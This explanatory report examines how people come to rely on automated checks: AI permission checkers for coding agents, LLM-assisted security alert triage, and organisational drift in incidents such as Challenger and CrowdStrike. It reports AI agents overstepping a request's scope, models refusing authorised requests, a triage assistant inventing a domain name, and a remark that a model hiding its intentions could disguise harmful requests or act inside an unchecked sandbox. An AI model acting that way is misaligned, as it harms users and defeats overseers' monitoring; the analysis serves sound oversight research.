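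These are close to best-case results, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key. Real users will forget some rules and get others wrong. The evidence on misses also comes from a single benchmark built to be ambiguous, and the rulings were inconsistent. On three occasions, Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Clear information may not be enough in other settings. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on pairs of identical requests, in which they had to carry out the authorised request and decline the unauthorised one. The models got both right in 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about who had permission, and in 49% when the system supplied it. Many still refused authorised requests, often because the data seemed sensitive. However, the models were acting as agents rather than as checkers.

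### Why one checker can miss 11% or 54%

The 89% catch rate and the results of Yang and colleagues concern different kinds of danger. Anthropic's vendor inserted a command that was clearly dangerous in itself. The commands in AmPermBench are ordinary ones, such as cancelling a job, that are wrong only because of whose job it is. Checkers seem good at recognising a destructive command but poor at guessing the limits of a vague request. Ji and colleagues also say their result reflects a different workload from Anthropic's and does not contradict Anthropic's result.

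A checker's overall miss rate therefore depends on the mix. If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that break only an unstated rule, then

overall miss rate = *u* × (miss rate on those actions) + (1 − *u*) × (miss rate on the rest)

If a control misses 54% of the dangerous actions that break only an unstated rule and 11% of the rest, its overall miss rate is about 15% when one dangerous action in ten is of the first kind, and about 33% when half are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports the actual proportion. The calculation also combines different tests and versions, so it only illustrates how much the overall rate can vary.

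A developer has an advantage over any checker here because she knows what she meant. If a prompt shows that the agent is about to delete a colleague's files, she can refuse without having written a rule about ownership. It's unclear whether she would notice, and Yang and colleagues didn't test people. The 13.6% figure doesn't answer that question, because Anthropic's testers were looking at commands that were dangerous whatever the user had intended.

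### What a good average leaves out

A checker that outperforms people who barely read the prompts may still do worse than careful reviewers. The participants in Yan's experiment who ruled on every action missed about 40% of the overreach, less than half the testers' rate. Defenders of automated checkers can fairly reply that few people stay careful through a hundred prompts. But a company can use different methods for different operations, and could assign a handful of critical ones to a rested specialist with time to read. None of these tests compares a checker with such a specialist.

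An average also counts every miss equally. Suppose 990 dangerous actions would each destroy an hour of work and ten would each destroy 10,000 hours. A checker that caught 890 of the small ones and none of the large ones would have a catch rate of 89% but prevent less than 1% of the loss. Real checkers probably do much better, since they take severity into account, as Codex's ratings show. Anthropic has also listed sending code or secrets outside the organisation among the actions its checker should never approve, whatever the user says. That rule works only if the checker recognises the leak. Anthropic's engineers wrote in May that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and they have put most of their effort into limiting what an agent can reach. Resilient Cyber recommends combining such fixed limits with a checker.

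A shared checker can also expose many companies to the same flaw. Suppose 10,000 companies encounter the same malicious package. If a separate reviewer at each company has an 86.4% chance of approving it, about 8,640 companies will install it. If they all use one checker that has an 11% chance of approving it everywhere, the average is only 1,100, but there is an 11% chance that all 10,000 install it and an 89% chance that none do. Real checkers are less uniform, as the varying rulings on those 24 actions suggest, and human reviewers share some blind spots too.

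A maker can fix a shared flaw for everyone at once, but the fix may come too late. Resilient Cyber describes an incident in which compromised packages connected with LiteLLM, a software library, were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in 46 minutes. Auto mode normally lets an agent install packages that a project already lists, so it would not have stopped this kind of attack, and a person reading the same routine install command probably wouldn't have either.

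Tests also differ from real use in ways that can make a checker look better or worse than it is. AmPermBench contains far more ambiguity than a normal day's work, while Anthropic's experiment used only clear dangers. Developers may also change what they delegate once a checker is in place, such as by giving an agent a large, loosely described task overnight, and checkers do worst on vague tasks. Anthropic has also studied real sessions, but Willison still wants more independent confirmation and points out that an 89% catch rate means 11% of dangerous actions get through.

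Finally, people may stop watching once a checker takes over. Losing their review of individual prompts does little harm, because the testers caught only six of the commands that the checker allowed. It could be more harmful if people also stop paying attention to the task as a whole, because only they know the unstated rules.

### How much extra work would cancel the gain?

A lower miss rate reduces harm only if the number of dangerous attempts doesn't grow too much. The number that get through is the number of attempts multiplied by the miss rate. In Anthropic's experiment, the miss rates were 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the checker, so the gain disappears when

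attempts with the checker ÷ attempts with prompts = 86.4 ÷ 11.0 ≈ 7.8

If agents make 100 dangerous attempts under manual approval, about 86 get through. With the checker, agents would have to make about 780 attempts for the same number to get through. This break-even point depends heavily on the miss rates.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Checker's miss rate | Break-even growth in attempts |
|---|---|---|
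| 86.4% (Anthropic's testers) | 11.0% (the same commands) | 7.8 times |
| 40.4% (Yan's participants) | 11.0% | 3.7 times |
| 86.4% | 54% (Claude Code in the study by Yang and colleagues) | 1.6 times |
| 10% (an imagined careful reviewer) | 11.0% | 0.9 times |

Only the top row compares people and a checker on the same commands. The other rows show how sensitive the result is. In the bottom row, the checker is slightly worse even with no growth. Severity also matters. If the checker's misses do three times as much harm on average as the testers', the 7.8 falls to 2.6.

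The available growth figure is far below 7.8 times. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts also grew by 25%, the checker would still let through 84% fewer of them than the testers did. But pull requests are a poor measure of what agents attempt. A developer who goes from running one agent for eight hours a day to running five around the clock increases daily agent-hours from 8 to 120, or 15 times. If the rate of dangerous attempts per agent-hour stayed constant, nearly twice as many would get through as before.

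That rate may well fall as agents improve or as users state their rules more clearly. The additional attempts also come with more work done, and the risk per task is still much lower than with inattentive approval. A company that benefits from the work may reasonably accept the total risk in exchange, but its customers, whose data the agents can reach, are exposed to that risk too.

### Safer on average, and banned from the freeway

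Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, defended the new default by comparing it to self-driving cars, which he said are safer than the drivers who distrust them. Driverless taxis do have a good record, but they also show that a system can outperform people on average and still be unsafe in a particular situation.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurers' research institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. This is better evidence than anyone has for a permission checker, because it is based on real accidents, adjusts for distance and includes an outside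 study.

Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. They had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps taken after similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in California that year.

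The 82% figure is compatible with the ban. Taxis drive few of their miles past freeway construction sites, so even a serious weakness there barely affects the average, and near misses don't count towards an injury rate. The figures for the worst accidents are less certain. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, or 55 fewer, which implies that only about three occurred. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data for covering only urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance.

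California responded by restricting the cars where they had performed badly and letting them continue on city streets. Anthropic and OpenAI set similar limits on their checkers, but mostly as advice. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In its current documentation, it warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells users not to rely on it in place of review for sensitive operations. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do the damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't checked.

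Unlike the freeway ban, which works whether or not a passenger knows about construction sites, Anthropic's advice works only if a developer recognises that her task is sensitive. She would probably recognise this before changing a payroll database, but she is much less likely to before asking an agent to clean up some old files. Yang and colleagues found that the checkers approved most of the out-of-scope actions on that kind of clean-up request.

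## How do security analysts come to rely on automated alert triage?

Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) usually review an action after it has happened, whereas a developer answering a permission prompt can still stop it. Analysts have to work out whether a login, a download or a burst of network traffic was part of an attack, and if they wrongly close the alert, the intruder carries on. They have more alerts than they can read, so software sorts them. Newer tools also investigate alerts and write the reports, and some close alerts without showing them to an analyst.

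### From detection rule to closed alert

An alert begins with a detection rule, a description of suspicious activity that software compares with records from computers and networks. A rule might fire when someone signs in from an unfamiliar country. Software then removes duplicates, filters out known false alarms and puts the rest in a queue, often ranked by severity. A tier 1 analyst, the first person to look, finds out which computer was involved, who uses it and what else it did around that time. The analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to more senior analysts. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review.

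Most alerts are harmless, partly because rule writers prefer false alarms to missed attacks. A rule can also work as written and still flag legitimate activity, such as an administrator using a tool that intruders also like. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts came from real attacks. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the real attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. Out of 10,000 alerts, it will flag the one attack and about 100 false alarms, so even an analyst who reads only flagged alerts will find an attack in about one of every hundred.

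Published figures vary widely because people count at different points in this process. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes 1.2 million alerts that reached the security company Sophos's triage stage in six months, or about 6,600 a day across its customers. About 13.5% of them led to an investigation. That is far above 0.01%, but these alerts had already passed through several filters, and many things deserve investigation without being attacks. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites industry reports that put false positives at 40–45% of alerts and academic work that puts them near 99%. These percentages are hard to interpret without a definition of "false positive", since some people would include alerts about the administrator's legitimate work and others wouldn't.

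### Alerts that nobody opens

Analysts don't get to many of the alerts they receive. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of alerts. Survey figures on this subject need some caution, because companies that sell SOC products pay for many of the surveys. Tilbury and Flowerday's (2024) review of automation bias in SOCs cites reports from three such companies, Vectra AI, Devo and Tines. Vendors benefit if the alert backlog looks unmanageable, though that doesn't make their figures wrong.

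Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which an analyst makes no decision. In practice, leaving an alert unread has the same effect as closing it as harmless. When the software ranks an alert so low that analysts run out of time before reaching it, the ranking in effect determines that outcome. This is unsupervised reliance on the ranking, even in a SOC that has never switched on automatic closure.

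If *u* is the share of real attacks whose alerts nobody opens, and *m* is the analysts' miss rate on the ones they do open, then

overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

If a SOC ignores 62% of its alerts and ranks them no better than chance, even perfect analysts would miss 62% of the attacks. If the ranking instead puts 90% of attacks among the alerts that analysts read, and analysts miss 20% of those attacks, the overall miss rate is 28%. A SOC can't tell which situation it is in unless someone checks a sample of the ignored alerts.

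Overloaded analysts also take shortcuts of their own. According to Ndichu and colleagues, they suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the tools' scores, which leaves blind spots that a careful attacker could exploit. Tilbury and Flowerday note in *Humans and Automation: Augmenting Security Operation Centers* (2024), a companion paper to their review, that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts.

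The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target is the usual example of a correct warning that nobody acted on in time. Intruders stole customers' payment-card details even though a vendor's security software had raised alerts. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them false.

Automation bias would have made analysts more likely to act on the warning, since it inclines people to believe the software. It could have contributed only indirectly, for example if an analyst dismissed the alert because a tool had scored it as minor, or assumed that another product had already blocked the attack. Alert fatigue and automation bias need different treatment. Filtering out some alerts may help a fatigued analyst, but she could also come to trust the filter too much.

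### Asking a language model for help

Analysts seem to have used language models fairly cautiously at first. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what one did, and in another 22% they asked for help with writing. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context but made the decisions themselves.

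The 4% is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because it measures how analysts phrased their questions. When someone asked what a command did, GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour, and an analyst could easily take a verdict from that. The model had no access to eSentire's internal systems, so it could hardly have investigated an alert by itself. The researchers did not measure whether its answers were accurate or whether the analysts' decisions improved.

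Analysts relied on the model more over the ten months, going from fewer than ten queries a day to over 30 a day by early 2024, although a small group accounted for most of the increase. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors.

Analysts' stated preferences also suggest caution, at least for important decisions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 SOC practitioners, most valued language models for repetitive jobs such as reporting, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Over-reliance was one of their main concerns. However, Tilbury and Flowerday's survey of 720 analysts, *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (2025), found that analysts preferred either entirely human or fully automated handling and had little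 interest in sharing a task with automation. If that preference holds in practice, a task that analysts stop doing by hand may go straight to full automation, without a stage in which a person still checks the machine's work.

Tilbury and Flowerday's review of 48 articles, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, describes over-reliant analysts as people who no longer look for information that would confirm or contradict the automation. This is a useful test because it concerns what analysts do before they agree with the automation, and agreeing may be reasonable if they have checked. The review is less useful for judging how common the problem is, because for automation bias itself it cites cockpit experiments by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues, whose participants were doing a very different job from security analysts.

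### An AI companion in a university SOC

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) looked much more closely at how analysts take up a tool that investigates alerts. They spent 14 months in the SOC of a large American university, where most of the analysts are students. Two doctoral researchers joined as tier 1 analysts, learned the job and built an AI companion around it. When given a ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), the companion looks up suspicious addresses in threat databases, searches the logs for the computer involved and identifies its owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It can read the SOC's systems but can't change them, and a person has to close the ticket.

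The other analysts could use the companion during the last four months of the fieldwork. Banstola and colleagues studied the 108 tickets these analysts ran through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Six analysts took part, all with at least six months' experience, but three of them handled 100 of the tickets.

The researchers compared the wording of each draft with the report the analyst finally filed. The median reuse score was 96.7%, though even a report written from scratch scores around 50% because it mentions the same addresses and names. Analysts tended to take a draft almost whole or write their own. The score was at least 95% on 59 tickets, below 75% on 28, and in between on only 21.

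They were much less willing to take the companion's verdict. The published counts imply the following table.

| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets, a third of the total. They deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets, almost half of the 70 drafts with a verdict of uncertain or malicious, but often kept the rest of the draft. On 26 tickets, they deleted the companion's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign.

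Some of these changes look well founded. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one rule about a tunnelling service, which lets outsiders reach a program on a private computer. University students often set up such services on their own devices, though one might be alarming on a company network. The analysts knew this, but the companion had no way to look it up. In one of the seven cases where the analyst closed as benign an alert the companion had labelled malicious, the companion had plainly mistaken an example in the alert's reference section for something found on the computer. Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls.

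The table is also consistent with analysts missing attacks that the companion labeled benign. Of the 36 changes, 34 made the verdict milder and two made it more severe, and analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts. Calling an attack harmless is the most serious mistake in triage, and analysts didn't catch the companion doing so on any of these tickets. The companion may never have made that mistake, but nobody independent rechecked the tickets, so the study can't rule out a missed intrusion among the 38. Even if a recheck found all 38 drafts correct, so small a sample would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8%.

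It is equally unclear whether the analyst was right to delete the uncertainty from the software's assessment. She may have removed only a distraction, but if she was wrong, anyone who later reads the closing report will find a confident verdict and no sign that the original assessment was uncertain.

### What the screenshots changed

Hardly anyone used the companion at first. It reported its lookups as text, and the analysts, who were used to attaching screenshots from the threat databases and logs, didn't want to rely on text that a model could have invented. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. On 28 May the researchers' new version began attaching a screenshot of the page behind each lookup.

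| | Before screenshots | After screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets run through the companion | 3 | 105 |
| Median reuse score | 50.0% | 96.7% |

Analysts used the companion for 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks. That rose to 47.9% in the last four, with a peak of 65.4% in one week. Three tickets are far too few for a baseline, and the researchers made other changes, including a new report layout in July. Still, they saw attitudes shift soon after adding the screenshots, and analysts kept at least some of the images on 95 of the 105 later tickets.

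The analysts had good reason to trust the screenshots more than the text, because the model couldn't produce images and the page came directly from its source. That makes a screenshot better evidence than the green check marks in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which only repeated the agent's own account. But a screenshot proves only that a particular search returned a particular result. It can't show whether the companion missed a search it should have made, or whether the verdict follows from the evidence.

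By Tilbury and Flowerday's test, the analysts kept looking for information. On 51 tickets they added at least one screenshot of their own, and on 12 they filled in details that the companion had failed to find. One analyst asked where a suspicious domain name had come from and discovered that the companion had made it up. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. It shows that the analyst was checking that ticket, but we can't tell from the errors people caught how many they missed. Analysts sent the companion a question or correction on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

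Several analysts also rewrote the companion's standing instructions to match their own investigation habits and preferred layout. Median reuse was 98.2% on tickets that ran under an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% under the original ones. A draft that follows an analyst's routine probably needs less editing. It may also be more persuasive than it should be, since it looks like something she would have written. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and the analysts who wrote their own instructions may already have been the keenest users.

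The companion saved the three main users an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket, though the comparison relies on their own estimates of how long tickets took by hand. One analyst reported using the saved time to examine tickets in more depth, and said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

This shows dependence but doesn't prove drift, because an analyst can use a tool on every ticket and still check it properly each time. The researchers tracked only how often analysts used the companion. To show that scrutiny was fading, they would also have needed to track how often analysts overruled or tested its drafts over the weeks. Banstola and colleagues expected some caution because analysts used the companion at their own risk during the study, and left open how trust might change if managers officially approved it.

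The SOC's managers had given only experienced analysts access to the companion, to reduce the chance that someone would miss a mistake in a draft. That safeguard may be hard to keep because student analysts stay for one to two years. If newcomers start with the companion, the SOC could soon have no analysts who learned the work without it.

### When the AI is wrong

A better test would use alerts whose correct answers the researchers already know, and have the AI get some of them wrong. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a simulation partly along these lines. Participants, not all of them professional analysts, triaged alerts with an AI tool whose advice was sometimes misleading. People who saw several correct recommendations early on often came to accept the tool's advice almost automatically. Those who saw an early error kept checking and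 overriding the tool, even after its advice improved. Participants were also more likely to accept confidently worded advice.

The results are suggestive, but they cover how often people accepted or overrode the advice and how quickly they decided, not how many attacks they missed. All participants saw the same alerts in the same order with the same advice, so it is unclear how some could have had a better early experience than others. The two groups may simply have been different kinds of people. Few studies have directly measured how accurately SOC analysts decide when their AI is wrong.

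The AI's own errors in triage are better documented. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs for a language-model agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. Every design missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as though an empty result proved that nothing had happened. An analyst who accepted such a dismissal without checking would be making a commission error.

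The improved design uses separate agents to propose a verdict, challenge it and judge the dispute, and it requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1% of attacks. Judging from the reported figures, it also escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts. At a rate of one attack in 10,000 alerts, it would send analysts well over 100 harmless alerts for every real one, so they would again be searching for rare attacks.

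The test set was also less varied than its size suggests. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating every alert from those rules would have missed only 2.2% of attacks. An agent wouldn't have that information in advance, and the 40% failures are still striking. But the 3.1% is weak evidence about quieter attacks, such as an intruder using a stolen password.

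### Closing alerts by imitating analysts

Unlike the university's companion, Turcotte and colleagues' system, AACT, closes alerts itself. It learns from what analysts did with similar alerts. For each new alert, it calculates how often analysts investigated the customer's other alerts in the same category, and how often they investigated those involving the same user or machine, over the past one, seven and 30 days. It also calculates the category rates across all customers. A statistical model uses these rates and other details to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate the alert. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert. Otherwise it sends the alert to the analysts with a priority score.

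At Sophos, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues put its miss rate at 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. They measured this by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise have closed. In nearly all cases, another alert from the same incident still reached a person. The two exceptions were discovered later, and both began with analysts who had mislabeled earlier alerts.

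This is a large saving for what looks like a small loss, and much better than leaving 62% of alerts unread. However, the miss rate is measured against what an analyst would have done. If analysts habitually dismiss the signs of a certain attack, AACT will dismiss them too, and the miss rate will not include those errors.

AACT also needs analysts' decisions to imitate, but it removes most of these examples by closing alerts itself. Suppose one category produces 100 alerts a month, and analysts used to investigate two of them. AACT then starts closing the whole category. If it counted its own closures as evidence, the investigation rate would fall to zero and stay there, even if attackers adopted the technique that triggers these alerts and 30 of the 100 became real.

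Turcotte and colleagues anticipated this feedback loop. They exclude AACT's closures from the training data for later versions, and the sample they send to analysts provides new human decisions. If analysts review ten of the 100 alerts in the example, they should find about three real ones. The investigation rate then rises to about 30%, which would justify no longer having AACT close alerts in that category.

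The remaining data still differ from what analysts used to see. In the six months of alerts that Turcotte and colleagues used for training and testing, AACT had already closed 728,834, leaving 474,034 with human decisions. Analysts had investigated 34% of those, compared with 13.5% of the original 1.2 million. Later versions are therefore trained mainly on alerts that an earlier version did not close, and the sample provides almost all their information about the rest.

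The sample in turn depends on analysts judging it independently. Nearly all of the sampled alerts should be harmless, and people tend to miss rare targets. AACT also displays its score beside the alerts in the analysts' queue. If the sampled alerts also have scores, an analyst who trusts them may label a real attack as harmless, and AACT's prediction will then enter the training data as a human decision. Something similar could happen at the university, where analysts filed 35 of the 108 reports with the companion's text essentially unchanged. A system trained on those reports would learn partly from another model's output.

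Careless labels would also make AACT look safer. Suppose it wrongly closes 4% of the alerts that deserve investigation, but the analysts reviewing the sample notice only a third of those mistakes. The measured miss rate would be about 1.4%, close to the figure Turcotte and colleagues report. As reviewers become less attentive, the measured rate falls while the real one stays the same or rises.

How far labels deteriorate is unknown. Turcotte and colleagues observe that people mislabel more alerts as their workload grows, so a shorter queue might improve the remaining labels. Customers also report most labelling mistakes, although they can report only the ones they notice. Turcotte and colleagues suggest in future giving more weight to labels from experienced analysts and to labels that several analysts agree on. Agreement would be less reassuring if the analysts had all seen the same score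 before deciding.

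## How do organisations lose their checks without deciding to?

AACT's designers deliberately kept analysts judging a sample of its alerts, but many organisations don't do this. A company can lose a check even while its policy still requires it and its staff still believe in it. Accident researchers have given three main accounts of how this happens, which differ on what changes first.

### Three accounts of drift

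The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. The rubber rings that sealed these joints had come back damaged from several earlier flights. The design didn't allow for any such damage, so the first case was clearly not what engineers expected. They analysed it and concluded that the seal still had a safety margin. After the shuttle flew again and returned, they came to treat some damage as normal, and they later accepted worse damage in the same way.

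Vaughan found that the people involved mostly followed NASA's procedures. They reported the damage, discussed it in formal reviews and recorded why they accepted it. In this account, departures that cause no harm become the new standard, and this shift should be visible in the organisation's own records.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving around within three boundaries, past which the organisation goes bankrupt, the staff can't cope with the workload, or accidents happen. Managers push work away from the bankruptcy boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the workload boundary by saving effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the accident boundary, which is the hardest to see because people notice an overspent budget or an exhausting week but not a shrinking safety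 margin.

Rasmussen thought that layers of protection make the problem worse, since removing one layer usually has no visible effect. Suppose one dangerous change reaches a company each month, and two reviewers work independently and each miss 10% of such changes. A dangerous change gets past both reviewers about every eight years. If a manager drops the second reviewer, a dangerous change gets through about every ten months. But there is a 73% chance that none gets through in the first three months, so the manager will probably conclude that the second reviewer was unnecessary.

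In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook studied how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Helicopter crews, fighter pilots and airborne radar controllers had each adapted the written rules to their own work. The helicopter crews, for example, were using an identification code that the fighter pilots didn't expect in that area. These adaptations did little harm while the groups had little contact, but when they interacted, each group acted as if the others were following the rules. Snook called this gradual separation of local routine from written procedure "practical drift".

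| Account | What changes | What should be visible before an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | The standard | Warning signs that people recorded and accepted, often of increasing severity |
| Rasmussen's model | The safety margin | Savings of time or money in several places, with nobody measuring the added risk |
| Practical drift | The daily routine | An unchanged written rule, and teams that each assume the others follow it |

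Suppose a company requires an engineer to read every command an agent runs on a live system. Under normalisation of deviance, a few unread commands cause no harm, so the company relaxes the rule. In Rasmussen's model, the company gives the engineer more agents to supervise. Under practical drift, the rule stays in force, but the engineer approves commands without reading them while the operations team assumes somebody has read them. An auditor could find the relaxed rule in the company's documents, but would need to time the reviews or watch people work to find the other two changes.

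### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Vaughan and Snook both started from a disaster and worked backwards, which makes it easy to see a path that nobody could have seen at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this problem in 1975 by giving people descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and telling some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than the others did. The warnings before the Target breach also look more obvious now than they would have among the analysts' other alerts.

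Starting from disasters also leaves out the organisations that bent their rules and came to no harm. Suppose that 80% of companies with a serious failure had been departing from their procedures, but so had 70% of companies without one. If 1% of all companies have a serious failure, the rate among those that depart from their procedures is only about 1.1%. Many departures are also sensible. Workers who want to disrupt an employer without striking sometimes follow every rule exactly, because much ordinary work depends on judgement.

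These are good reasons to distrust the word "drift" in an accident report, but they don't show that drift never happens. Vance and colleagues measured the decline in their students' refusals of risky apps as it happened. Showing the same thing in an organisation would require a dated baseline for how well a check worked, a later measurement that was worse, and a reason to think the lost part of the check mattered. A record of how long reviews take would be weaker evidence, since reviewers may have become faster without missing more.

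The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is some evidence that the pattern Vaughan identified wasn't just a product of hindsight. Foam from the fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing, and investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam loss after seeing it on most earlier flights. Vaughan had published her account of NASA seven years earlier. She hadn't predicted a foam strike, so the accident supports only the general mechanism she described.

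### How a control loses its supervisors

The loss often begins with a control that works well. OpenAI, for example, has an automated reviewer that checks every internal code change. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted the reviewer to make comments with the highest expected value:

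value of a comment = chance it is right × cost it saves − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 10%, the average is 6 − 5 − 9 = −8 minutes, so the reviewer should withhold the comment unless catching the fault would save more than 140 minutes. This policy is reasonable, but a review without comments can then leave out several possible faults that weren't worth an engineer's time to check. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating such a review as a guarantee of safety.

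Once a team treats a control as a guarantee, the control's record becomes a reason to check less. Reviews can then get shorter without anyone proposing it. Suppose four engineers each spend two hours a day checking 40 changes that the software has passed, or 12 minutes per change. Coding agents then triple the number of changes, and the time falls to four minutes. The software hasn't caused any trouble, so a manager moves two of the engineers to another project, and the time falls to two minutes without anyone having decided that two minutes is enough. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems that combine several agents.

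The company's statistics may even show an improvement. If the company counts completed reviews, the weekly total in this example rises from 200 to 600 while the time spent on each falls by five sixths. Counting the faults caught would be more useful, though that number could fall either because reviewers were missing more or because there were fewer faults to find.

OpenAI's published measures have a milder form of this weakness. Engineers change their code after 52.7% of the automated reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that the comments are useful, but it covers only the faults the reviewer mentioned. A test of how many faults the reviewer catches used faults that people had already identified. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer changes need fixing after engineers merge them, which is better evidence because it can include faults the reviewer missed. None of this shows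 that OpenAI's engineers have stopped checking.

In the example, the two remaining engineers still sign off each change. If a bad change gets through, investigators will find their names on the approval. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. The approval record also hides the problem, since it looks the same whether the engineer had 12 minutes to review the change or two.

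Organisations may take these steps in a different order or skip some of them. A vendor can also cause much of the change, as Anthropic did when it made automated approval the default in Claude Code. Organisations can also move staff into security work rather than away from it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in spring 2026, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work.

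### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. The company tests new versions of Falcon at length. It also sends out frequent smaller updates that describe suspicious behaviour to look for, which it classifies as configuration data, not code. An automatic check called the Content Validator examined each of these updates before release.

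CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that dated from February. The definition of a new type of detection listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as updates accepted any value for the twenty-first input, because the program then didn't need to read it. One of the updates on 19 July required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

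The Content Validator compared the update with the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and found nothing wrong. It didn't check that the program supplied all 21. Earlier tests had also missed the mismatch, because all 12 automated test cases that developers had written for the new type of detection accepted any value in the twenty-first field, as did the update that CrowdStrike used for a stress test.

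CrowdStrike then released the update partly because earlier releases had succeeded. In its preliminary review, published five days after the crash, the company said it had relied on the testing done before the first release in March, on trust in the validator's checks, and on four earlier successful releases of the same type, one in March and three in April.

Those four successes were no evidence at all about this fault. In general, a run of successes changes the odds that a fault exists as follows:

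new odds = old odds × (chance of the successes if the fault exists ÷ chance of the successes if it doesn't)

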